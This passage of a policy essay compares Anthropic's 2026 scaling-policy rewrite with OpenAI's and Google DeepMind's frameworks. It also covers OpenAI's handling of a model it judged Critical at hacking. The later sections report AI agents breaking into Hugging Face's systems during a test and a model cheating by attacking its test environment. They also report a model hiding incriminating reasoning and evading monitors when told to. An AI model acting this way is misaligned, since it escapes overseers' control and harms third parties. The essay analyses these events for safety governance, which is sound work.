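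But finding the flaws that Anthropic fixed in April and July didn't require a dangerous model. Readers pointed out the confusion between progress and productivity within about five weeks of the February rewrite. The problem of steady progress shows up in a simple example like Alder's 10 points, which anyone could have worked through in 2024. Publishing a draft definition early and inviting people to find cases it misclassified would probably have exposed these flaws just as well as waiting did.

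A critic would point out that Anthropic removed the entry-level threshold two weeks after admitting that it was getting hard to rule out models having reached it. The July wording made the threshold harder to meet by adding a comparison and changing "could" to "seems likely". It took effect a week before the date of the models that METR later judged to be within 2% of a doubling.

The July change probably didn't decide the August result, though. Anthropic's stated view was that its research was less than twice as fast as it would have been without AI, which wouldn't have met the April wording either. If Anthropic had been determined to avoid declaring the threshold met, it could have cited the uncertainty in METR's numbers to delay until after its share sale. Instead it made the declaration before any released model had met the threshold.

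This counts in Anthropic's favour, but less than it would have a year earlier. Under the March 2025 policy, crossing the higher research threshold would have required ASL-4 security, and so probably a long delay. By November 2026, crossing it mostly committed the company to plans it was already carrying out. Anthropic also made the admission in a document where leaving out a known risk can lead to lawsuits, shortly after an outside group had published similar findings. The case for early definitions is weaker if companies report honestly when their models cross a threshold, but this episode doesn't show whether Anthropic would do so if it meant a long delay.

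### The same question about weapons

Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons on 26 May 2026. Here the new wording seems more likely to have changed the result. The April version covered models that could "significantly help" threat actors, such as a moderately resourced team with expert support, make weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. The new version covers models that can "functionally substitute" for the rare experts whose knowledge is now the main barrier. A team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs must be able to use the model in place of one of a few hundred leading specialists, from designing the weapon to spreading it.

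Anthropic's only stated reason for the revision is that it better tracks the threat the company is concerned about. There is a reasonable case for the change, because "significantly help" is vague enough that a good search tool might qualify. Asking whether a team still needs to recruit a particular kind of expert gives testers something definite to look for. Anthropic also made one part of the threshold stricter by counting weapons that are only as destructive as COVID-19.

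Less than three months later, The Next Web reported, Anthropic acknowledged in its August Risk Report that its models may give significant help to the relevant threat actors, but concluded that they did not meet the new threshold. That acknowledgment is close to the April definition. The models still might not have met that definition, because it also required them to help with weapons far worse than COVID-19. But a reader who had relied on the April wording would have expected a different kind of answer in August, or at least an explanation of why the help didn't count.

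Crossing either version of the threshold would have required fairly little of Anthropic. It planned to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses of its models and to advise governments on detecting such weapons. A company in this position could remove most of the suspicion by judging its next few models against both the old wording and the new. If the results differed, outsiders could see which models the change had moved below the threshold and judge whether the reason for the change was good enough.

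## Anthropic's 2026 rewrite: future levels replaced by arguments for safety

Anthropic stopped writing future safety levels with version 3.0 of its policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. It had first promised to define the next level before it was needed, and later to describe the safeguards for each threshold before they were needed. It now describes the argument a developer should be able to make about the risk from a dangerous model, and leaves the developer to find safeguards that make that argument true.

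In the rewrite, Anthropic also turned its most demanding requirements into recommendations for the whole industry, which it doesn't promise to follow alone. Uncertainty about which controls a future model will need is a good reason to ask for an argument instead of a list, but it doesn't justify making the argument optional. Anthropic justifies that change by arguing that if careful companies pause while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful ones will lose their ability to do safety research. It wrote that this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for.

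### What a developer should be able to argue

The policy centres on a table that lists four thresholds and shows Anthropic's own plans next to its recommendations for everyone. Some of the recommendations refer to the numbered security levels of RAND, an American research institute. One of these levels, SL4, is meant to stop state-level attackers from stealing a model.

| Threshold | What every developer should be able to argue | What Anthropic plans to do regardless |
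|---|---|---|
| Known kinds of chemical and biological weapons | Individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe | Maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | The same for well-resourced teams, probably with security close to SL4 | Extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses, and advise governments on detection |
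| Sabotage by a model that people rely on heavily | The model won't make a later global catastrophe substantially more likely | Report on the model's abilities and tendencies, the monitoring and the risk |
| Automated research | The same for teams backed by leading states, malicious insiders and the models themselves | Carry out a list of safety projects and report on them |

The sabotage threshold best shows why someone might prefer arguments to lists. Suppose Alder's current chatbot writes much of the company's code but can't hide a flaw from a competent reviewer. Alder can argue that the chatbot is too weak to sabotage anything unnoticed, so it hardly needs further safeguards. If next year's model can hide flaws, that argument fails, and Alder has to show that its monitoring would catch them or that the model has no tendency to deceive. Alder's safeguards change without anyone having to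 amend the requirement. A list written this year would probably demand controls that Alder doesn't need yet and miss some that it needs later.

The drawback is that these arguments depend on the quality of their evidence. Anthropic warns that by the time models automate research, they may also do much of the analysis behind a company's risk assessment. A developer would then have to consider whether the models had manipulated the evidence that they are safe.

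Anthropic still uses the term ASL-3 for protections it already has in place. It dropped the lists only for future levels, where it had found them "overly rigid". *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* is a personal defence of the rewrite by Karnofsky (2026), who had led it and by then worked at Anthropic. He explains that a list makes sense when people understand what belongs on it, which he thinks is at least moderately true of ASL-3.

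The recommendations set good goals early and leave the detailed controls for later. But if Alder adopted them on Anthropic's terms, it would not be promising to meet those goals.

### Risk Reports and the people who check them

Anthropic does bind itself to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, estimating how much risk remains after its safeguards. In each report, it must state whether its models have crossed the thresholds and why it thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk. It can fall short of its own recommendations to the industry, but it must disclose whether it has. It must also describe notable changes to the safeguards since the last report and any missed goals.

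Karnofsky has some evidence that such reports affect behaviour. In May 2025 Anthropic wrote a report on its ASL-3 safeguards, which became a model for the new reports. Afterwards, when staff discussed changing the filters or exempting a customer from them, someone would often point out that they would have to explain the change in the next update. He thinks this discouraged changes that added risk, though staff could still make them.

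Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve a Risk Report and then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. But the board and the Trust must both approve the report if Anthropic wants to go ahead with a risky model largely because competitors' models make its own contribution to the danger small. In that case, Anthropic must also describe how its competitors compare, what good it does by staying at the frontier, and what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation.

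Outside reviewers get a nearly unredacted version of the report, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. They can criticise anything as long as they don't reveal confidential details, and they may not have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships with its staff. Full review is required only when the report is heavily redacted and covers a model that crosses the research threshold. Karnofsky concedes that this threshold should ideally be lower. He was wary of promising more because a reviewer could make unfair claims about private information that Anthropic couldn't rebut in public. Impartial reviewers are also scarce, since many of Anthropic's employees have friends in AI safety and may become major donors to the non-profits best qualified to do the reviews.

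Later versions strengthened some of these checks and weakened others. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the Trust regular briefings along with its new powers over outside review. In July it promised to disclose every redaction in the public reports. But according to its changelog, Anthropic also stopped sharing the unredacted reports with all regular staff in the July version. At least 200 employees now see them, and the others get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic was growing and wanted to limit who could read its most sensitive information. The change weakens a check, because the company counts on employees to object if the public version leaves out something important, and it didn't specify how it would choose who sees the full reports.

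Anthropic also narrowed the set of unreleased models that a report must cover. In February, a report had to include any unreleased model that posed significantly more risk than Anthropic's public models at any of the four thresholds. By July, only extra risk from sabotage or automated research counted, so a report no longer had to include an unreleased model just because it was much better at designing weapons.

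### When Anthropic still promises to delay

Until February 2026, Anthropic described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless it had safeguards that would "keep risks below acceptable levels". Readers took this to mean that Anthropic would pause if it couldn't build those safeguards, and Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. The new policy contains no such general commitment. Anthropic promises to delay only if it has built, or is about to build, a model that crosses the research threshold, and only under certain conditions.

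| What Anthropic knows about competitors at or near the research threshold | What it promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that there are none | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that all of them can make strong safety arguments | Delay until it matches or exceeds their overall reduction of risk, as far as it can tell |
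| At least one of them can't make such an argument | No promise to delay |
| Too little evidence to say | No promise to delay, only to use its judgement |

The third row is the most worrying. If even one careless company is close behind, Anthropic has no obligation to wait, however well its other competitors behave, because Anthropic thinks pausing alone would give that company the lead. Yet Anthropic's reason for the rewrite was that it expected to have careless competitors.

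The weapons thresholds don't trigger a delay. If a model could replace a leading weapons specialist but couldn't automate research, Anthropic would have to strengthen its filters and give the public a Risk Report. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund say it is unclear whether Anthropic would pause even if it couldn't meet the modest commitments it makes regardless of what competitors do.

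Anthropic also promises to make a "significant effort" to match any competitor's safeguard that is much better than its own and would cost it no more to introduce, but says it won't necessarily delay anything to do so. In April it added that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the policy doesn't cover, which it was already free to do.

### Ambiguous tests

The first of Anthropic's three reasons for the rewrite was that it had been hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. The company had hoped that crossings would be clear, so that it could use them to persuade governments and other companies to act. Instead, its models reached a "zone of ambiguity" in biology, where it could not argue that the risk was either low or high.

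The long laboratory trial didn't settle the question, and Anthropic neither named it nor gave any figures. Karnofsky describes what seems to be the same study as a well-resourced randomised controlled trial whose results were still forthcoming. He wrote that more than nine months after activating ASL-3, Anthropic still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. Without the trial's design and figures, outsiders can't tell whether it was too small to detect an effect or found a modest one.

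Anthropic's other complaint about such trials is that more powerful models are available by the time the trials end. Suppose Alder's trial takes nine months and Alder releases a new chatbot every three. The results will describe a chatbot three generations old. If novices did much better with its help, the current chatbot is probably dangerous too, since it is presumably at least as capable. If they did no better, the trial doesn't show that the current chatbot is safe, since it may be more capable than the one tested.

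The 2024 rules required stricter safeguards when it was unclear whether a model needed them, so a company in Alder's position would have to apply them and keep them. This worked well at ASL-3, where the safeguards were practical enough for Anthropic to apply as a precaution. It would work much less well if the stricter safeguards required stopping for years. Anthropic would have to stop when it could no longer show that a model was safe, perhaps long before it could convince anyone else that the model was dangerous. Karnofsky thinks this gap could be vast, and that a company that paused during it would seem to be raising a false alarm.

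So ambiguity is a good reason not to attach a very burdensome response to an uncertain threshold, but it doesn't count against the precautionary approach in general. It would also support adding less burdensome intermediate steps, which the old policy could have accommodated.

### Slow governments

Anthropic had expected that some later safeguards would need government help, and had hoped the world would see the dangers by the time those safeguards were needed. By 2026 it judged that governments had moved slowly and that American policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. Anthropic counted it as a success that state and European rules now required companies to publish frameworks, but safety had made little progress at the federal level.

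This explains why Anthropic didn't want to pause alone, but not why it acted in February 2026. Karnofsky says the poor prospects for regulation were already known and didn't prompt the change. Slow government action also isn't a reason to leave higher levels undefined, because officials who eventually want to act will need something specific to enact. Karnofsky would instead offer them a system inspired by American drug regulation, in which developers choose their methods but have to prove their case to someone else.

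Williams and Freund, writing in March, pointed out that a pause might have influenced governments by showing that Anthropic took the danger seriously enough to lose money over it. Karnofsky expected the opposite in the current political climate, and thought rivals would use the pause to raise funds and recruit. He also compared the situation to a race in which the leader can most credibly propose a draw, but that argument works only if the leader does propose one. Williams and Freund thought that Anthropic's lobbying fell short of what was needed by its own reasoning. This criticism has weakened since the autumn, when Amodei asked for legislation that would include speed limits.

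### Security that one company can't build

Anthropic's last reason was that a company might be unable to build the higher safeguards alone. It quoted a RAND report on protecting model weights, which says SL5 is "currently not possible" and will probably need help from the national security community. SL5 is the standard for stopping top-priority operations by the most capable cyber powers.

The quoted RAND statement is about SL5, a higher standard than the one Anthropic would have needed next, so it doesn't show that ASL-4 was out of reach. Williams and Freund equate the old ASL-4 security standard with SL4, and Anthropic's new recommendations also mention SL4, even for automated research.

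Karnofsky goes further, claiming that ASL-4 itself was unrealistic in the time available. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the relevant thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to protect the model weights from state-backed attackers by then, except by pausing or by restricting the models so severely that the effect would be much the same. He may be right, but this is an insider's judgement, and others can't check it as they could an engineering estimate.

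Later evidence from Anthropic is mixed. In May 2026, after initial discussions, the company doubted that isolated networks were feasible within a year or two. By October it had built prototype environments to measure how much such isolation would slow its staff, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. This progress suggests that part of the problem was easier than Anthropic had thought in May, but it was far from isolating the whole company, and Anthropic had put little work into the matching physical security.

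### Pressure on the people who measure risk

Karnofsky's best argument for the rewrite comes from what he saw inside the company. As Anthropic's models approached the higher thresholds, he felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities". Everyone knew that declaring a threshold crossed could force a pause and badly damage the company. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result, but he expected the pressure to grow.

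Critics in 2023 had predicted roughly this pressure. They would conclude that someone other than the company should do the measuring, whereas Karnofsky concluded that the penalty was too severe. Without the penalty, a company has less reason to deny that a model is dangerous, and Anthropic's declaration in November 2026 that it had met the research threshold fits his prediction. But an honest report is also less useful if the company doesn't have to do much in response.

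He thinks goals motivate people best when they are ambitious but achievable. ASL-3 gave Anthropic's teams a shared and urgent target, and he credits it with making the models much harder to misuse for weapons. Preparing for ASL-4 had no such effect because the goals seemed "daunting and abstract". Staff could either gamble on long shots or improve security gradually and hope that they would not need ASL-4 soon. He compares this to a runner, who will finish faster by aiming for a personal best than for a world record.

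He also thinks the old policy distorted priorities even where it worked. In pursuing ASL-3 security, Anthropic concentrated on a few measures to prevent theft of model weights, especially limits on how much data could leave its network. He worries that it neglected many small, dull improvements that would have protected it against a wider range of attacks. If so, a precise requirement can do harm by drawing effort away from measures it doesn't cover.

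### People who had relied on the promise

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, accepts much of this but thinks a company is still responsible for the consequences of making a promise, even when it is right to abandon it. He thinks Anthropic broke important promises that people had relied on, which made it harder for companies and governments to trust one another. He is glad that Anthropic announced the change before it had to act on it, which he finds more honest than keeping the promise on paper and breaking it when releasing a model.

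Oliver Habryka, whom Mowshowitz quotes, takes a similar position, though he wants Anthropic to stop scaling and campaign for a pause. He considers the old policy unworkable and thinks Anthropic should never have published it, so he doesn't want the company to pause merely because the policy required it.

Anthropic's defenders can point out that the promise was never absolute, because the policy already had an exception in case competitors were careless. Williams and Freund conclude that all the commitments were conditional in principle. They describe the rewrite as a change in the starting point, from strict safeguards that Anthropic could relax if others were careless to looser ones that it will tighten if others are careful or if it has a clear lead.

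Mowshowitz replies that this is a large change. Under the old exception, another company had to have reached the dangerous threshold already or be about to. Now Anthropic can be the first to cross it. The old wording also read like a provision for emergencies, and few people would have guessed that it described the normal case.

The timing supports his complaint about reliance. Karnofsky began pushing for the new approach in February 2025. Anthropic's May 2025 version still opened with the commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and the company kept that wording for another nine months. During that time, employees, officials and customers were reading a promise that the person leading its revision already considered a mistake. Karnofsky was one adviser, though, so his view alone was not a company decision, and changing the policy took a lot of work.

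Karnofsky wants people to judge each revision on its merits, without assuming that loosening a commitment is bad. That is reasonable for a technical rule, such as how often to run a test, but harder to accept for a promise meant to limit what the company could do when its judgement changed. If Alder's investors lend it money because it promises to keep a reserve, they won't be satisfied to hear that Alder has found a better use for the reserve, even if that is true.

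Williams and Freund first reacted negatively but became more favourable as they studied the details. They thought Anthropic could keep its promise to pause and fall behind, keep it and later invoke the exception, or drop it openly, and they preferred the last. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. Their main remaining worries are that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the new reports, and that Anthropic still sets its own goals and grades its own progress. They suggested inexpensive commitments Anthropic could have made regardless of what competitors did, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals.

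Mowshowitz makes a similar objection to the argument standard, writing that Anthropic promises to make a good argument and then decides what counts as one. He sympathises with a company that can't list every point at which it would stop, but thinks it's a bad sign if the company can't name any. Karnofsky says he has a private document about when a pause would be right, which he may adapt for publication. Outsiders could compare even a non-binding version with what Anthropic later did.

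### The Roadmap's first eight months

To motivate its staff, Anthropic now uses a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of dated goals, in place of the old requirements. It doesn't treat the goals as hard commitments, but says it will "strive to avoid" making one easier just because it can't meet it. Karnofsky expects the fear of embarrassment, annoyed managers and poor performance reviews to provide much of the motivation that the threat of a pause used to provide.

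Anthropic (2026) lists the changes to these goals, and Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) keeps the original wording, so readers can check the results against what the company first promised.

| Goal | First target date | Result by 19 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Write an internal report on how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | Finished on 29 March |
| Start one to three unconventional security projects | 1 April 2026 | Two under way by 2 April |
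| List the parts and costs of an extremely secure research environment | 15 May 2026 | Moved to 30 September, then "broadly achieved" |
| Publish proposals for policymakers | 1 July 2026 | Declared complete on 8 July |
| Build a prototype that checks which weights produced an output | 30 September 2026 | Achieved |
| Keep Claude's training and behaviour in line with its constitution | 1 October 2026 | Partly achieved, then retired |
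| Find jailbreaks better than outside bounty hunters do | 1 January 2027 | Achieved on 6 October |

The most impressive result was on the jailbreak goal. Anthropic compared its automated system with the outsiders who had competed for rewards between April and September. The comparison used the same eight questions about biological weapons and three generations of filters, for a total of 24 tests. The system beat the best human submission in 23 and tied in one. It took one or two days, while the outsiders had taken weeks or months. Anthropic ran the comparison itself and had not yet published the details, but the test was close to the one it had set in February.

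Anthropic postponed the secure research environment ten days before it was due. It wanted staff to work on general security first, which it thought would do more good. Karnofsky wanted this kind of flexibility, and the explanation matches his worry about neglected basics, but a company could give the same explanation for almost any delay.

The constitution goal had the weakest result. Claude's constitution describes how Anthropic wants the model to behave. The company kept the public version up to date and made research into the model's internal workings a regular part of its assessments, but it tested its safety arguments less thoroughly than it had intended. It also stopped routinely running a new check on its training data, because the check had found nothing that existing reviews missed. The check may have been redundant, or it may have been bad at finding problems. Planting known faults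 in the data would help to distinguish the two, but Anthropic doesn't mention having done so.

Anthropic had already loosened part of this goal in July. The goal was originally to update the public constitution within 90 days of changing the internal one. Under the new wording, the 90 days begin only when Anthropic deploys a model trained on the change. Anthropic called this a clarification, but it can give the company much more time.

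Anthropic's record on these goals is good, considering that there is no penalty for missing them. However, most of the goals were to write something, start something or build a prototype, and Anthropic had said it was highly confident about several of them. The harder goals come later, including the broadest security goal, which is to make a strong majority of a long list of improvements by July 2027. Anthropic thought its models might automate research as soon as early 2027 and expected to have met most of its goals by then. It declared the research threshold met in November 2026, eight months before the security work was due to be finished.

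### Whether a defined ASL-4 would have survived

Leaving ASL-4 undefined probably made it easier to drop, because nobody could point to a particular safeguard that Anthropic had promised and would no longer build. Williams and Freund note that the ASL-4 standards disappeared but add that Anthropic had never clearly defined them. The vagueness also affected the work, since staff who found the goals daunting and abstract might have made more progress with a written standard and a schedule.

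The main obstacle to ASL-4 was the goal of stopping state-backed attackers, and people at Anthropic understood that well enough without the details. A longer description of ASL-4 would not have made that goal cheaper to meet. Anthropic also dropped a requirement that it had defined and could meet. This was the written case about a model pursuing its own goals, which the entry-level research threshold had called for.

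The ASL-3 protections survived the rewrite. Anthropic had defined them early, but it had also built them, found them practical to run and used them for nine months. A board can delete a requirement for future security in one meeting, whereas removing filters that already work would be a visible step backwards.

A detailed ASL-4 in 2023 therefore might not have saved the promise to pause, but it could have revealed the problem sooner. Anthropic would have had to begin the security work then or admit that it couldn't do it, before so many people had come to rely on the promise. The rewrite came almost two and a half years after the first policy, and Karnofsky didn't think two more years would be enough. Time was short partly because Anthropic started late. An earlier start would have helped least with SL5, which RAND expected to require the government's help.

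## OpenAI and Google DeepMind: thresholds named years ahead

In December 2023, OpenAI described a level of hacking ability it called Critical, which no model was close to at the time. In September 2026, it announced that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached that level. This is the best available test of the thresholds-only design, in which a company describes distant dangers early and chooses the safeguards later. Anthropic gave up on ASL-4 before any of its models had to meet it, so its history can't show what happens when a model reaches a level described years earlier.

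### Four levels for every danger

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) covered four kinds of danger: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and models acting autonomously. It graded each from Low to Critical, with a definition and a reason for every grade. OpenAI called the grades speculative and expected research to refine them.

OpenAI planned to score each model twice. Testers would first try to elicit the most harmful behavior they could from a version without safeguards, possibly one trained specially for the misuse being tested. They would then run the same tests with the safeguards on. The second score would determine what OpenAI could do with the model.

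| Level | What the model can do in cyberattacks | If it still scores this with safeguards on |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Help with side tasks such as translation | OpenAI may release it |
| Medium | Make skilled attackers much faster, for instance more than twice as fast | OpenAI may release it |
| High | Find new ways into well-protected systems unaided, or carry out a detailed attack plan | OpenAI may develop it further but not release it |
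| Critical | Exploit unknown flaws of every severity in all software unaided, or invent and carry out new attacks from a general goal | OpenAI may only do work that makes it safer |

OpenAI therefore specified what the safeguards had to achieve, but not which safeguards to use. It gave examples, such as releasing a model only to trusted customers or removing dangerous material from its training data, but didn't assign them to levels. For a model that was Critical without safeguards, it also wanted dependable evidence that the model wouldn't start anything that dangerous unless told to.

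OpenAI's rules applied to forecasts as well as test results. In one of its worked examples, staff find a better way to prompt a model and calculate that the next model will reach Critical in cybersecurity within six months. OpenAI stops training that next model until there are safeguards that will keep it at High, and an outside auditor checks them before the model becomes Critical. OpenAI wrote that safeguards at the higher levels would take time to build, and it planned an internal roadmap to have them ready.

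### What the 2025 rewrite kept and dropped

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of 15 April 2025 removed the Low and Medium levels because the company had not used them in running the policy. Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the lower levels had still helped people think about how dangerous a model was. He understood the Critical level to mean that a company should stop training the model and ideally go back to an earlier version or delete it, which was stricter than anything OpenAI had promised.

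The categories changed too.

| Category in 2023 | What happened to it in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Kept, with a new definition of Critical |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Chemical and biological kept, the rest moved to a list of topics for research |
| Model autonomy | AI self-improvement kept, while self-copying and long unsupervised action moved to the research list |
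| Persuasion | Removed |

OpenAI's removal of persuasion from its framework attracted the most attention. Goldman and Kahn (2025) led *OpenAI updated its safety framework* with the news that OpenAI no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI explained that the framework covers only harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, and that persuasion didn't meet its criteria. It said it would deal with political manipulation through its product rules and misuse investigations.

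OpenAI's 2025 definition of Critical hacking is easier for a model to meet than the 2023 version, which makes it stricter for OpenAI. The 2023 version required a model to exploit flaws "across all software projects", so a single very secure program might have kept a model from meeting that part of the threshold. The 2025 version requires flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems". The other way to reach the threshold, by inventing and carrying out new attacks, stayed the same. OpenAI made this change almost sixteen months before it had a model that might qualify, when it had little to gain or lose. It didn't include the change in its changelog's list of key changes.

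The definition of Critical for weapons became narrower. Under the 2023 text, a model was Critical if it could help anyone make a known weapon. The 2025 text removed this criterion, but a model that could help people with basic technical training make one remained at High.

OpenAI's threshold for AI research became much more exact. A model is Critical if it can act as a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI's example of a generation is the step from its o1 model to o3. Anthropic's 2026 threshold requires only a doubling of the pace, but it partly compares progress with a pace that nobody can observe, whereas OpenAI compares it with the pace in 2024.

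OpenAI also stopped scoring models with their safeguards on, which it now called a flawed approach. Such scores can mislead. If Alder trains its chatbot to refuse requests for help with hacking, the test score falls, even if any determined attacker can get past the refusals. Banning accounts that make those requests protects Alder's customers but leaves the score unchanged. Under the 2025 rules, OpenAI lists the ways a model could cause severe harm, matches safeguards to each, and decides how to measure whether they work. The safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

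This reasoning is better, but the result is no longer fixed. In 2023 a release required a score of Medium, whereas in 2025 it required someone to judge that the remaining risk was small enough. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Zach Stein-Perlman, who followed AI companies' safety policies, found the new version clearly better but thought it wasn't much of a commitment because it said so little about how sure OpenAI had to be.

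### The blank at the Critical level

OpenAI described its safeguards for High models over several pages. It required security practices such as outside audits and multi-factor authentication, and gave examples of protections against malicious users and against a model that misbehaves on its own.

OpenAI specified no safeguards or security controls for Critical models. In all three categories, it wrote that it would "halt further development" until it had specified ones that would meet a Critical standard. It also expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. Stein-Perlman pointed out the lack of specified safeguards and controls at the time.

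As written, the halt is a very cautious default. It resembles the hole that Hubinger wanted in every policy, which a company can't train past until it knows how to fill it. The weakness is that OpenAI decides when the halt ends. It only has to have "specified" its safeguards, which it could do by writing a page of requirements. A separate rule requires the safeguards to sufficiently minimise the risk during development, but OpenAI judges this too.

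OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or a delegate he chooses, makes the decision. He or his delegate appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can decide without the group. A board committee can review decisions, and the full board can reverse them.

The 2025 framework also has a clause that lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer. This last condition limits how far OpenAI can lower its safeguards, but if several companies had such a clause, each could keep weakening its safeguards in response to the others while staying slightly more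 protective than the worst of them. OpenAI didn't cite the clause when it explained its decisions about Astra.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, a companion document written to meet the company's legal duties, has three tiers for each of several risks. The third tier for cyberattacks repeats the Critical definition almost word for word. But the document describes safeguards for OpenAI's models in general and still doesn't say which ones a third-tier model needs. It also brings back manipulation as a risk, with an approach OpenAI calls exploratory.

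### Google DeepMind's critical capability levels

Google DeepMind began with a similar gap and filled part of it sooner. Its Frontier Safety Framework, first published in May 2024, names critical capability levels, which are abilities that could make a model seriously dangerous without extra protection. The first version covered autonomy, biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI research. Google DeepMind aimed to run what it called early-warning tests after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning.

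In February 2025 Google DeepMind recommended a level of security for each threshold, using RAND's scale. It recommended roughly SL2 for models that gave serious help with weapons or cyberattacks, and SL4 for a model that could fully automate AI research. It asked for a safety case instead of a list of protections on use. It also described two levels of a model's ability to undermine human control. It proposed monitoring the model's written reasoning at the first level, but treated protection at the second as a research problem.

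In September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation. It also extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

In the spring of 2025, then, the three companies had left different things open at their highest levels.

| Company | Example of a distant threshold | What it had written about the safeguards |
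|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Helping a state's weapons programme | Security that could stop state-level thieves, with details due before a model needed them |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Fully automating AI research | Security of about SL4, with a safety case for use |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many critical systems | A halt until it had specified something |

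Google DeepMind's version was the most useful to its security staff because they could compare their current protections with the level they would need. OpenAI's version gave its staff a reason to work quickly but didn't set a level of protection for them to reach. However, Google DeepMind's security levels were recommendations, while OpenAI had said what it would do if it wasn't ready.

### Astra reaches the level

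OpenAI was already dealing with an emergency when Astra approached the Critical level. In July 2026, agents running on another of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a hacking test. OpenAI immediately paused jobs in its research clusters that let its best models run code or use tools that could reach the internet, then decided one by one which ones could resume.

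On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it couldn't rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), along with stricter controls. These included isolated test environments, limits on network access, better protection for the weights, and monitoring of everything Astra did as an agent. OpenAI paused any work on Astra that didn't yet meet the new requirements.

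OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave more detail eleven days later. For two weeks, OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release. In this kind of training, a model practises tasks and is rewarded for doing them well. OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold, though smaller ones continued. Many Astra jobs had yet to move to more secure systems.

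| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI had concluded about Astra | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | It might be Critical | Announced stricter controls and paused work that didn't meet them |
| 18 August | It might be Critical | Kept the largest training run on hold and said it would revise the framework |
| 28 August | No new finding announced | Restarted the largest run |
| 1 September | It was Critical | Judged the safeguards good enough for release |
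| 3 September | It was Critical | Released Astra, with its most advanced hacking abilities limited to a group of testers |

OpenAI based its finding on tests and expert assessments. Astra scored 100% on a public test of exploiting known flaws. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had recently become public. Astra again did much better than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had reported. When experts tested it on a well-protected browser, it found a way to take over the computer of anyone who opened a particular file. It also found a way to gain full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary account.

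This is impressive evidence, but the threshold requires success against "many" critical systems, and OpenAI described only a few. A company that wanted to avoid the label could have argued that Astra hadn't yet qualified. To its credit, OpenAI applied the label anyway. Defining the threshold early probably helped, because outsiders could compare the definition with the results, and OpenAI would have had to explain why such a model didn't meet it.

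### Who decided that the safeguards were enough

OpenAI wrote the Critical safeguards itself, mostly between the July break-in and the end of August. *Path to Astra* says the safeguards had to stop malicious users from getting Astra's help with serious attacks, and to detect and contain harmful actions that Astra took on its own. OpenAI "believed" the safeguards did both well enough, but didn't say who had approved that conclusion. It had promised on 7 August to work with government agencies and AI safety organisations, but only to test what Astra could do.

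The published results are encouraging. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into helping with attacks, compared with 59% for Sol. At Astra's refusal rate, an attacker who made ten independent attempts would succeed at least once about 59% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI has other systems that block requests and ban users. But outsiders can't calculate the remaining risk from these figures, and OpenAI had not published a passing score.

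OpenAI also gave the models very hard or impossible hacking tasks and left tempting ways to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Sol tried to cheat this way in 56% of tests and Astra in none, a result directly relevant to what happened at Hugging Face. OpenAI acknowledges in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra is better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade OpenAI's monitors, it sometimes succeeded. A model that hides its intentions more easily could look better behaved in tests, although OpenAI's other evaluations suggested that Astra was more likely to respect limits.

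### Whether OpenAI halted

On a strict reading of the 2025 framework, OpenAI should have stopped developing Astra until it had specified Critical safeguards. It stopped only some of the work, continuing whatever met the new controls, and it restarted its largest run four days before declaring the safeguards sufficient. OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before a model reached Critical, but it was only starting to do so on 18 August. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the document being rewritten mostly dated from 2023. On 1 September, OpenAI still judged Astra by the threshold it had written in April 2025.

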